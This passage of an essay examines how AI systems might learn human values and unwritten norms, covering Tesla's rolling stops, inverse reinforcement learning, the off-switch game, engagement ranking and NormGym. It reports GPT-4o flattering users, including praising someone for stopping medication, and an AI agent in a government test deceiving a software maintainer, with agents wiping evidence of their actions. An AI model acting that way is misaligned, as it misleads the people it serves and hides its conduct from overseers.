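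These results count against the idea that a machine without an upbringing must sound morally clumsy, but they are much weaker evidence that the advice was good. Developers train chatbots on such ratings, so high marks are unsurprising, and raters may approve of a mediocre judgement because it is written fluently and considerately. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) also reports that an early ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Readers tended to move towards whichever answer they had received, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. If people regularly consult such systems, the verdicts that researchers later collect from those people will partly reflect the systems' advice.

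## Inferring what people value from what drivers and users do

Delphi's workers and the Moral Machine's players only had to give opinions, and people do not always live by their opinions. Engineers can also try to infer what people value from what they do. American law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, even if the road is empty. Many drivers slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll on, including some who would say in a survey that everyone should stop. Unless someone prevents it, a car trained on their driving will learn to do the same.

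### Tesla and the rolling stop

Tesla is the usual example, but its cars' first rolling stops were not learned. In October 2020 the company added a "rolling stop" feature to Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver at all times. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions for the feature. For example, the driver had to enable it, the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles an hour, and the system had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

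Somebody at Tesla had therefore put a careful driver's habit into words, much as Tanaka did with the baker's twist. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no collisions that the feature had caused. In 2023 it recalled all 362,758 cars with the system. Fortune (2023) lists failing to stop completely among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at intersections.

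Tesla then changed how the system worked. In *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, Chen quotes the company describing version 12 as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips". According to InsideEVs, Elon Musk said at a demonstration that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of code and version 12 had almost none. During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

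This is the best public evidence that a car learned the habit from people, but it is weak. It comes from one intersection and the company's own explanation, and the 0.5% figure depends on how slowly a car must move to count as stopped. Still, Tesla evidently found that its system would not learn to stop from ordinary human driving.

The regulator's current inquiries are mostly about other things. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars, based on 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Most of the reports involved red lights or driving in the wrong lane. Some cars had apparently stopped at a red light and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. Few human drivers do this, so imitation is an unlikely explanation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla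 for its records and did not list rolling through stop signs among the alleged violations. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026) reported that Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to answer.

In October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) described the review as still under way. That month the regulator also began examining a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. It has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. A separate inquiry, described in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), concerns how the system performs when glare or dust obscures its cameras.

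Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla confirmed to the regulator that driver assistance was engaged in a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025. This does not establish whether the system failed to detect the stop sign or had learned to give it little weight.

An observer at the roadside also cannot tell why a car is speeding. A Belgian road-safety group drove a Tesla for about 400 km in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h. This might be imitation, since Tesla says its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic. It might be design, since the driver chooses a speed profile and some profiles exceed the limit. It might also be a mistake,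 since the screen often gave the limit as 50 even when the system had recognised a sign for 30.

### Which customs a car should copy

Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* defends the system partly by arguing that Americans speed almost daily and often treat limits as minimums. Sweden's transport administration objected that letting automated systems speed systematically could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. Tesla has since promised to exceed the limit by no more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. That would allow 33 km/h on the streets where the Belgians averaged 44 km/h.

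A car that ignored every custom would also be unsafe, and might get stuck. Richtel and Dougherty reported in the *New York Times* in 2015 that one of Google's early self-driving cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward to claim their turn. Drivers also cross a solid line to give cyclists more room, which most cyclists appreciate.

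The rolling stop and the crossed line are both common and can both be illegal, but they differ in who benefits and who bears the risk. A driver who rolls through a stop saves herself a few seconds and mainly endangers a pedestrian she has failed to see. A driver who moves over for a cyclist gives up a little convenience to protect someone else. This difference seems a reasonable basis for deciding which customs to copy, but an engineer could not find it by counting how often drivers follow each one. Driving records also come only from drivers, so they include nothing from children who cross the road outside a school, although speeding endangers them most.

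A self-driving car still has to model bad driving habits, because it must predict what other drivers will do. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026) describes a clip in which a Tesla had begun to cross an intersection when another driver ran a stop sign. The Tesla's owner had assumed the other car would stop, but the Tesla braked and let it pass. If engineers deleted every unlawful manoeuvre from the training data, the car might obey the law but fail to predict when other drivers would break it.

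### Copying behaviour and working back to goals

The simplest way to learn from drivers is imitation learning, in which a model learns to do what a person did in each recorded situation. The model is trained as Delphi was, with drivers' actions in place of workers' verdicts. If 1 driver in 200 stops fully, a perfectly trained model gives a full stop a probability of 0.005. A car that always takes the most probable action would never stop fully, so it would be slightly worse than the drivers it learned from. To make a full stop as likely as rolling through, the builders would have to count each full stop 199 times.

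Imitation also has technical weaknesses. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a van by recording a human driver. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back from the edge, and Pomerleau had to create artificial ones. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees the light may learn to brake only when the light is already on, instead of learning the driver's reasons for braking. The classifier that recognised horses by their watermark made the same kind of error.

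Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reasons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which gives each outcome a score, and learns to behave in a way that earns a high total. The inverse method starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a function R under which the observed behaviour does at least as well as any alternative:

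expected total of R under the observed behaviour ≥ expected total of R under any other behaviour.

They noticed that too many functions satisfy the condition. If R is zero everywhere, for example, all behaviour is equally good, so the condition holds trivially. They therefore added their own preferences, such as for simple functions and for those that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

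The method can still learn a good deal. Suppose that a driver judges her options by

score = −a × (seconds lost) − b × (chance of a crash) − c × (1 if she breaks the rule)

and that none of the three weights is negative. A full stop costs her three seconds, and rolling through a clear intersection adds a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. If she rolls, we learn that

3a > b/1,000,000 + c.

At an intersection behind a tall hedge, where rolling adds a chance of one in 10,000, she stops. So

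3a < b/10,000 + c.

Both can be true only if b is greater than zero, so she cares about crashes. She may also care about the rule, but less than she cares about three seconds of her time. A car that used this information could handle a blind bend she had never driven round, while a car that only imitated her might not.

### The same driving from different goals

All of this assumes that she chooses well by her own lights. Without that assumption, the method runs into a deeper problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe a person as a pair. R is the reward function, or what she wants. A planner p is the procedure that turns what she wants into behaviour, including all her weaknesses. An observer sees only her behaviour, π:

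π = p(R).

Many pairs produce the same π. Here are four accounts of a driver who rolls through a clear intersection.

| What she wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To save time | Does what serves her aim best | Rolls |
| To obey the rule | Is careless and thinks she has stopped | Rolls |
| To stop fully | Does what serves her aim worst | Rolls |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Rolls |

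The third row seems absurd, but any pair that fits can be turned into one like it by reversing the sign of every reward and replacing the planner with one that treats each reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

This makes the problem worse than Wittgenstein's, where the teacher discovers the pupil's odd rule when the series passes 1000. An observer could watch the driver in every possible situation and still not detect a wrong pair.

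When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. One pair that fits any person's behaviour is a perfectly rational planner with a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. A program for this pair needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can have a much shorter program, because a program that describes the pair can also generate the behaviour. This account, in which she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, is empty, yet it is close to the simplest possible. The same is true of its reversed version and of the fixed routine.

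The true account is probably longer, because it has to include which parts of her behaviour come from her aims and which from her failings, and the behaviour alone does not contain that information. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no reason to choose the true account over the empty ones.

Program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages a realistic human psychology might be very short to write. But anyone who chose such a language for this purpose would be putting in the missing assumptions by hand.

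It is also fair to say that nobody believes there are drivers who systematically defeat their own aims. The first two rows are both plausible, though, and the car should act differently depending on which is true. If the driver is in a hurry, a car that serves her should roll through. If she is careless, it should stop, and perhaps warn her when she is driving herself. People usually settle such questions with other evidence. If she swears and says that she should have stopped, we conclude that she was careless. But this assumes that people's regrets reveal what they want. Her outburst is one more piece of behaviour, and it also fits a driver who values her time and likes to seem law-abiding in front of a passenger.

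Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them, much as no survey can establish what a car ought to do. Anyone who claims to have inferred a driver's wishes from her driving has therefore relied on some view about how people make mistakes. It may still be possible to know what she wants, since the result only rules out certainty from behaviour alone.

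### Russell's proposal

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of inverse reinforcement learning, proposed three principles for building AI systems around the idea. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. He counts almost everything people do as behaviour, including what they say.

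Russell wants the machine to learn what people are trying to achieve rather than copy what they do. In a 2017 talk he imagined a passport official who takes bribes to feed his family and send his children to school. A machine that understood this would help him pay for the school rather than start taking bribes itself. Separating people's aims from their actions is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument from inherited prejudice. It works less well when the aim itself is the problem, as it would be for a selector at St George's who wanted fewer foreign colleagues.

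Russell accepts that people choose badly. He points out that Lee Sedol, the Go champion, made moves against AlphaGo that guaranteed his defeat. The sensible conclusion is that Lee wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, not that he wanted to lose. Russell therefore thinks machines must interpret behaviour using what is known about human minds, including their limited foresight, emotions and habit of following routines.

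This answers Armstrong and Mindermann in practice without refuting them, because it supplies the kind of assumption they say is necessary. The assumption is safe for a Go champion, since everyone knows he is trying to win. It is harder to make for the driver at the stop sign. We can confirm from psychology that people are often careless and often in a hurry, but we can't tell from that which is true of her today.

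Uncertainty provides the other part of Russell's answer, because a machine that knows it may be wrong has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be the value to a person of something the machine might do, and let doing nothing be worth zero. If the person knows U and can veto the action, then

E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

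where E is the average over the machine's uncertainty. The left side is the value of letting her decide and the right side is the best the machine can do alone, so it never loses by deferring to her.

Suppose the car estimates a 60% chance that its owner would welcome a rolling stop, worth 1 to her, and a 40% chance that she would strongly object, worth −4. Rolling is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Asking her is worth 0.6, because the car then rolls only if she would welcome it.

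But this requires her to answer correctly. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 0.6 − 2.2e, which falls below zero when e exceeds about 0.27. The car would then do better to stop without asking. To estimate e, the car needs a theory of when people's answers reflect what they want, so asking her doesn't remove the need for the missing assumptions.

Other people's wishes count as well as the owner's. Russell rejects machines that serve only their owners and would have them weigh everybody's preferences, including the pedestrian's. He makes an exception for the wish to see other people suffer, and suggests that designers could reasonably bias machines against it. I think that is plainly right, but it is a moral judgement that does not come from observing behaviour, which can show that some people enjoy others' suffering but not that this is wrong.

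### Clicks and what users say they want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a vast scale. Code that Twitter published in 2023 ranked posts by a weighted sum of the probabilities of various user reactions. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, while reporting a post had a large negative weight. The following example compares two invented posts and leaves out the other reactions.

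| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a friend's puppy | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 4% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.41 = 0.43 |

The insult ranks higher even though far fewer people like it. The formula counts an angry reply as much as a friendly one, so it treats users who can't resist an argument as if they want more of them.

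For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited about 800 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected posts from two versions of each person's feed. One was Twitter's own ranking, and the other showed the latest posts from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

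Of the political posts that Twitter's ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said that the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they were less keen to see them than the chronological ones. Across posts of all kinds, however, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection. Clicks were therefore some guide to what users wanted overall, but a misleading one for political posts.

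The researchers also ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility but risked reinforcing echo chambers, because people tended to favour posts from their own side. Someone who sincerely asks for fewer angry posts may also be asking not to hear from people who disagree with her.

The study shows that users' answers conflict with their clicks, but not which of the two reflect their real preferences. The clicks may be lapses, but people may also tell researchers what they would like to be true of themselves. Like the rolling driver's behavior, a user's reply to an insult is ambiguous, because she may enjoy the fight or regret it each time. A company has to decide which evidence to trust, and one that earns its money from advertising has an obvious reason to trust the clicks.

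A feed can also change the people it learns from. Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable, for instance by nudging them towards more extreme views. Their later clicks would then fit the system's model of them partly because the system had changed them.

### A model that flattered its users

A user who presses "thumbs up" means to express approval, so ratings look like better evidence than clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model was excessively flattering. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone for stopping their medication.

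OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

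A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose training can favour either an honest answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Main reward | Reward from user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has a weight of 1 − w, flattery earns the higher total reward once w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The ratings do no visible harm until w passes that threshold.

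The users probably meant it when they approved of the flattering answers. A person can enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant and still want to know whether it will fail. Her rating records how she felt when she read the answer. At that point she has no reason for regret, unlike the driver who swears at herself for not stopping, and she may not discover that the advice was bad until she has spent her savings.

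The model had done well in OpenAI's standard pre-release tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release it measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something wrong but could not describe it precisely enough to outweigh the good results.

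## Learning a community's unwritten rules by taking part

Children learn partly by getting things wrong around other people. A child who grabs a toy hears the other child shout and sees her father frown, and she knows at once that she has broken a rule, even if nobody says which. A model receives clicks, ratings and driving records as data, usually long after people produced them. Some writers on AI think machines need an upbringing more like the child's.

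Rahul Matthan makes the case in "Raising AI", a 2026 column for the Indian newspaper Mint. He begins with a British government test in which an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, deceived a software maintainer to complete an exercise. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. People know a vast number of unwritten dos and don'ts, which they absorbed from family, school and work.
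2. They keep to these mainly because they want the people around them to think well of them, and less because they fear the law.
3. An AI agent wants nobody's good opinion and feels no shame.
4. Written rules, guardrails and constitutions (documents that set out how a company wants its model to behave) cannot make up for this.
5. So agents that have only these will keep doing things that any human would recognise as wrong, and developers may have to raise them among others who judge them.

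### Ignorance or indifference

The argument combines two explanations of the deception. The agent may not have known that people object to such tricks, or it may have known and gone ahead anyway. More upbringing might solve the first problem but not the second.

Ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Delphi could already predict most people's verdicts on everyday acts in 2021, and the journalist Parmy Olson (2026) points out in *AI's Original Sin is written into its training, says Parmy Olson* that companies train their current models not to lie. Fortune (2026) reports that agents in the British tests also wiped evidence of what they had done. A person who does that usually knows that somebody would object. Wiping evidence is a weaker sign of such knowledge in a language model, because written accounts of hacking often describe people covering their tracks, and a model could just be reproducing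 that step.

The agent may also have treated the exercise as permission to deceive. Companies sometimes hire security testers to lie their way past a receptionist, which is acceptable because the company has agreed to it. According to Olson, the British testers had given a cybersecurity challenge to a model without its usual guardrails against hacking. Fortune quotes a guest on a BBC programme who said that Anthropic's agents, in another case, had only done what people told them to do. If the agent in Matthan's example made this kind of mistake, it had the norm against deception but misjudged whom the permission covered. A human tester would probably have realised that an outside maintainer had not agreed to anything.

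Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the situation to the same model beforehand and asking whether the agent may deceive the maintainer. If the model answered yes, it would lack the norm or misunderstand the norm's limits. If it answered no and then deceived the maintainer, the norm would be present but too weak to affect its behaviour. Bai and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-4's answers about stereotypes and how it assigned workshops.

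Matthan's description of agents as having only rules is also slightly out of date. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of Microsoft's AI division, quotes Anthropic's aim that its model Claude should act as "a genuinely ethical person would in Claude's position". A developer who trains a model towards that aim is trying to give it a character, which is more than a list of prohibitions. The head of Microsoft AI dislikes the attempt. He agrees with Matthan that agents have no underlying motivations, but wants them to stay that way and simply follow instructions.

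Matthan proposes giving agents lasting identities and a record of their conduct that others can check before dealing with them. He thinks an agent would then have a reason to behave, since others may refuse to deal with it if it has a bad reputation. This seems sensible, but it does much less than a good upbringing, which mostly leads people to behave even when nobody is looking. A record deters only misconduct that others discover, and an agent that erases the evidence keeps a clean record.

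An agent also cannot use its reputation as a guide unless it can work out what the others disapprove of. Several research groups have tested whether language models can work this out.

### Why researchers use silly rules

Much of this research follows the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, whose account of norms centres on the sanctions that uphold them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study she helped to lead, calls the ability to learn such norms "normative competence". An agent has it if it notices sanctions, works out which behaviour prompted them, and adjusts how it behaves and how it sanctions others.

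Many norms prevent harm, but others, which Hadfield and her colleagues call "silly rules", have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as rules about what to wear on one's head or which words count as rude. People often punish breaches of these rules as seriously as breaches of rules that protect somebody. Hadfield and her colleagues think silly rules help to hold a community together because they make it easier to see whether its members enforce their rules at all. A newcomer to an office might wait years to see how it deals with theft, but she will see within a week what happens to someone who turns up in shorts. From this she can guess how seriously her colleagues take their other rules.

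Silly rules are also useful in experiments because they help show whether a model has learned a rule by taking part. A model that queues politely in a simulated shop may have learned to do so from its training text. If the local rule is that the queue must zigzag, the model can learn it only from what others do and how they react.

### Fifty hidden rules

Li and colleagues built a simulated grid world laid out as one of ten public places, such as a café, a bank or a library. A newcomer has two tasks there, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Simple programs control the five to nine other agents, which wear orange, green or blue shirts and go about their own business.

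The same hidden rule, one of 50, applies to everybody. For example, nobody may leave by the left door, everybody may move only on even-numbered turns, or agents in orange must sit in the top left corner. The newcomer can break the rule, but it is then marked with a red cross for one turn and loses 20 points, as much as it earns for reaching both goals.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, and after each step the model writes down its current guess at the rule. One of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer can see it get penalised. The researchers then run six new visits, three to the café and three to a place the model has not seen, and give the model its final guess to work from. They arrange each visit so that the shortest route breaks the rule. A visit is a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

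| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new place | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best performance on each rule) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller models almost never succeeded. The larger ones navigated easily. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures seem to come from lacking the rule, since giving it the rule in a sentence more than doubled its success. This fits Kambhampati's complaint that people make machines work out what they could simply be told. But real communities seldom list their unwritten rules, and a regular at the café might fail to think of many of them if asked.

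The human figure is easy to misread. Fifty people each tried two rules from a set of 25, so about four people tried each rule, and the researchers reported only the best performance. The 88% works out as 22 of the 25 rules. If every attempt had the same chance q of success, the chance that at least one of four people succeeded would be

1 − (1 − q)⁴

which is already 0.88 when q is about 0.41. Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, and the result confirms that they can. It does not establish that an average person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

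### Learning from one's own penalties

Li and colleagues used a separate model to rate the accuracy of each guess the newcomer wrote. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own penalties, less after other agents' penalties, and hardly at all after the newcomer watched others behave correctly. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the newcomers kept receiving penalties after that.

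In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep a certain distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves within its sight that broke this supposed rule, and none drew a penalty. Even on the assumption that half of all breaches go unpunished, the chance of seeing 173 unpunished breaches in a row if the rule were real would have been 0.5¹⁷³, or about one in 10⁵². The model revised its guess only when it received a penalty itself. It had guessed a rule of segregation that this community did not have, which recalls the finding of Wu and colleagues that models can form prejudices nobody taught them.

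Part of the difference may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. According to their appendix, the prompt stated the newcomer's own penalties in words, while the picture showed penalties as red crosses. The model also saw only the last ten steps in full, plus a few earlier ones that had involved penalties, so it soon lost the record of uneventful good behaviour. The presentation doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because at the rate of the example, ten steps would have contained about 30 moves that contradicted the model's guess.

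Most participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own penalties. The difference between learning by watching and learning from penalties would matter outside a simulation. Li and colleagues imagine a robot starting work in a care home, where nobody has written down how residents line up for snacks or who may change the television channel. A robot that learned only from its own penalties would have to upset somebody to discover each of these rules, whereas a new employee could learn many of them by watching.

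Training helped a little. The researchers took a small model that had never succeeded, trained it on 33 of the rules, and tested it on the other 17. Training it to choose permitted moves raised its joint success to 2.0%, while training it to judge other agents' moves left it at zero. Training it to do both raised joint success to 13.7%, or about 7 visits in 51. Its guesses still hardly changed with what the other agents did.

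Collins thinks a person must take part in a community to keep up with its standards. These agents do take part in one, but it is very simple. Its rule never changes, its members cannot explain themselves or make an exception, and every breach brings an immediate, visible penalty. Penalties among people can be harder to recognize, since a person who offends her colleagues may notice only that nobody asks her to lunch.

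### Copying the habit along with the rule

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied a sanction closer to this. The newcomer, a small language model, joined two others in discussing difficult exam questions. The other two enforced a hidden rule about how to write, such as including a smiley face or using the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". If the newcomer's message broke the rule, they answered "No response." and withheld their solutions. Seeing the others' reasoning improved the newcomer's answers, so it had a good reason to learn the rule.

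With only a record of the last ten discussions, the newcomer seldom followed the rule, even when a much stronger model played the part. The researchers then added a second model, which studied earlier discussions and edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. This helped considerably, though the results varied with the model, the instructions and the rule. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word exactly twice was hard. In some of the failures on the word rule, the model may have learned the rule but miscounted.

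Next, the researchers gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but individual members also used a different symbol, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish". The editing model inferred that every message needed all four. Across the experiments, the models that followed the real rule most often also copied the largest number of irrelevant habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule.

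Suppose the rule is to include a star, and the others also like to add a triangle. The invented messages below illustrate what a newcomer would need to find out.

| Message | Star | Triangle | Do the others reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |

After the first two messages, the rule could require either symbol or both. The third message shows that the triangle is unnecessary. A newcomer that always copies everything never learns this, because it never sends the third message.

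Wynn and colleagues also tested habits that used up space in short messages. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the members habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Both the newcomer and the editing model were told about the limit, so it would have been sensible for the newcomer to drop the sonnet. But with nearly every design, the newcomer got more questions wrong and followed the real rule less often. With the best editing model, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. The researchers concluded that the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. This is plausible, because the designs that had copied most also got worse by the most, but the word limit alone may have made some of the answers worse.

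NormGym includes a similar test with a different result. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight. It did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors. In one of them, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the rule about the door.

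The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different models and tasks. Most of the models in *Reading the Room* were smaller, and NormGym's test covered only rules that a strong model had already learned perfectly. One of the editing models in *Reading the Room* was told to make the newcomer's message consistent with earlier ones, so the researchers had arguably asked for the habits to be copied. In NormGym, a newcomer that walks without pausing soon finds that this has no consequences.

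Models may also earn some of their NormGym scores by copying. Li and colleagues examined the models' final guesses and found many invented rules alongside the real one. Of the separate rules that Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis. In one case it correctly described the shape of the queue but also invented an exit route and areas to avoid. An agent can follow such extra rules without losing points, much as a nervous guest can get through a dinner without a mistake by copying everything her neighbour does.

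Children copy unnecessary actions too, which psychologists call over-imitation. If an adult taps a box with a stick before opening it, many children will tap the box as well, even though the tap does nothing. According to research that Wynn and colleagues review, they often do so because they take the tap to be how one is supposed to open the box. This can be a reasonable bet. If q is the chance that the action is a norm, L the cost of breaking it and c the cost of copying, it pays to copy when

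q × L > c.

With q at 0.2 and L at 10, a child should copy a tap that costs 1 but not one that costs 3. Keupp and colleagues reported in 2016 that preschool children do copy less when an unnecessary action has a material cost. The models in *Reading the Room* apparently did not make this adjustment, and this difference from the children is more informative than the copying itself. It does not show that language models in general can't make the adjustment, since few of the models tested were among the strongest available.

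### Norms that researchers had to state first

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reports much better results with unwritten rules between people and machines. In the study, pairs of people played a game in which one controlled the speed of a pedestrian and the other the speed of a car as both approached the same crossing. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. A collision wiped out both scores and carried a penalty of 100 points for the car and 150 for the pedestrian.

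The researchers compared good and bad games among 3,456 played by 96 people, and found three features of the good ones. The first was that the outcome became predictable early. They measured this by the entropy

h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the estimated probabilities that the pedestrian crosses first, that the car does, and that they collide. If all three are equally likely, h is about 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, it is about 0.57.

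Second, one player pressed ahead while the other gave way. The researchers expressed each player's attitude as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism, and in good games the two angles added up to about 90°. Third, both players recognised who had the advantage, for example because one was closer to the crossing.

Yang and colleagues added these principles to the prompts of five language models, which then tended to risk collision less without becoming too cautious to cross. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained fast programs to copy one model's decisions under different prompts. When people played with the program based on the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a program whose prompt only described the game. It was also 43% higher than when two people played each other. But it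 was only 12% higher than with a program based on a prompt to avoid risk, so caution accounts for much of the fourfold gain.

The researchers did most of the learning, despite the paper's title. Like Tanaka at the bakery, they studied skilled people and put part of their skill into words. Programs trained to imitate the recorded games did worse than the one based on the stated principles. A program trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its training games didn't show how players recover from a bad start. Pomerleau's van had the same problem. The study is good evidence that people can usefully state some tacit norms, but it does not show an agent absorbing them by taking part.

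These may also not be norms in Hadfield's sense, since the game's designers set the penalties and the players did not punish each other for breaking a shared rule. The third principle would need particular care on a real road. Even from equal positions, the car tended to go first, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. A real car that followed this custom would take priority because the pedestrian would be hurt more in a crash. Many traffic laws give pedestrians priority at crossings to prevent this.

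### What a good upbringing would have to include

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful that machines could learn ethics much as people do. He compares learning ethics to learning a language. Many linguists used to think that babies hear too little speech to learn grammar without an inborn module for it. Railton replies that babies hear a great deal and learn from it actively, forming expectations and correcting them when surprised. Within weeks of birth they distinguish speech from other sounds, and by nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do. Computers have learned much of the structure of language by similarly general methods, so a system that observed people living together might learn which features of a situation matter ethically.

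He doesn't think this requires human feelings. A program might translate the line "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" well without feeling nostalgia. Governments and companies have no emotions of their own, yet they can make commitments and keep to norms. If he is right, Matthan's third step matters less than it seems, because an agent could respect a norm without wanting anyone's good opinion. The comparison with companies is only partly reassuring, though, because companies consist of people who can feel ashamed, and they face courts and regulators when shame doesn't restrain those people.

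A more serious objection is that upbringing also passes on cruelty and conformity. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier work by Henrich and Boyd showing that group enforcement can sustain almost any rule, whether or not the rule does any good. Seven of NormGym's 50 rules assign doors or seats by shirt colour or stop those wearing different colours from mixing in one area. These rules harm nobody in the simulation, but bus companies and railway stations in the segregated American South enforced rules of the same form. An agent with perfect normative competence would have learned the segregation rules as easily as how to queue. On Hadfield's definition, it would also have learned to penalise passengers who sat in the wrong place.

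Railton might answer that children are not so passive. He cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are unfair or harmful. He also notes that babies watch how adults treat third parties and use this to decide whom to learn from. So upbringing can produce critics as well as conformists, as Ryle's account of training also suggests.

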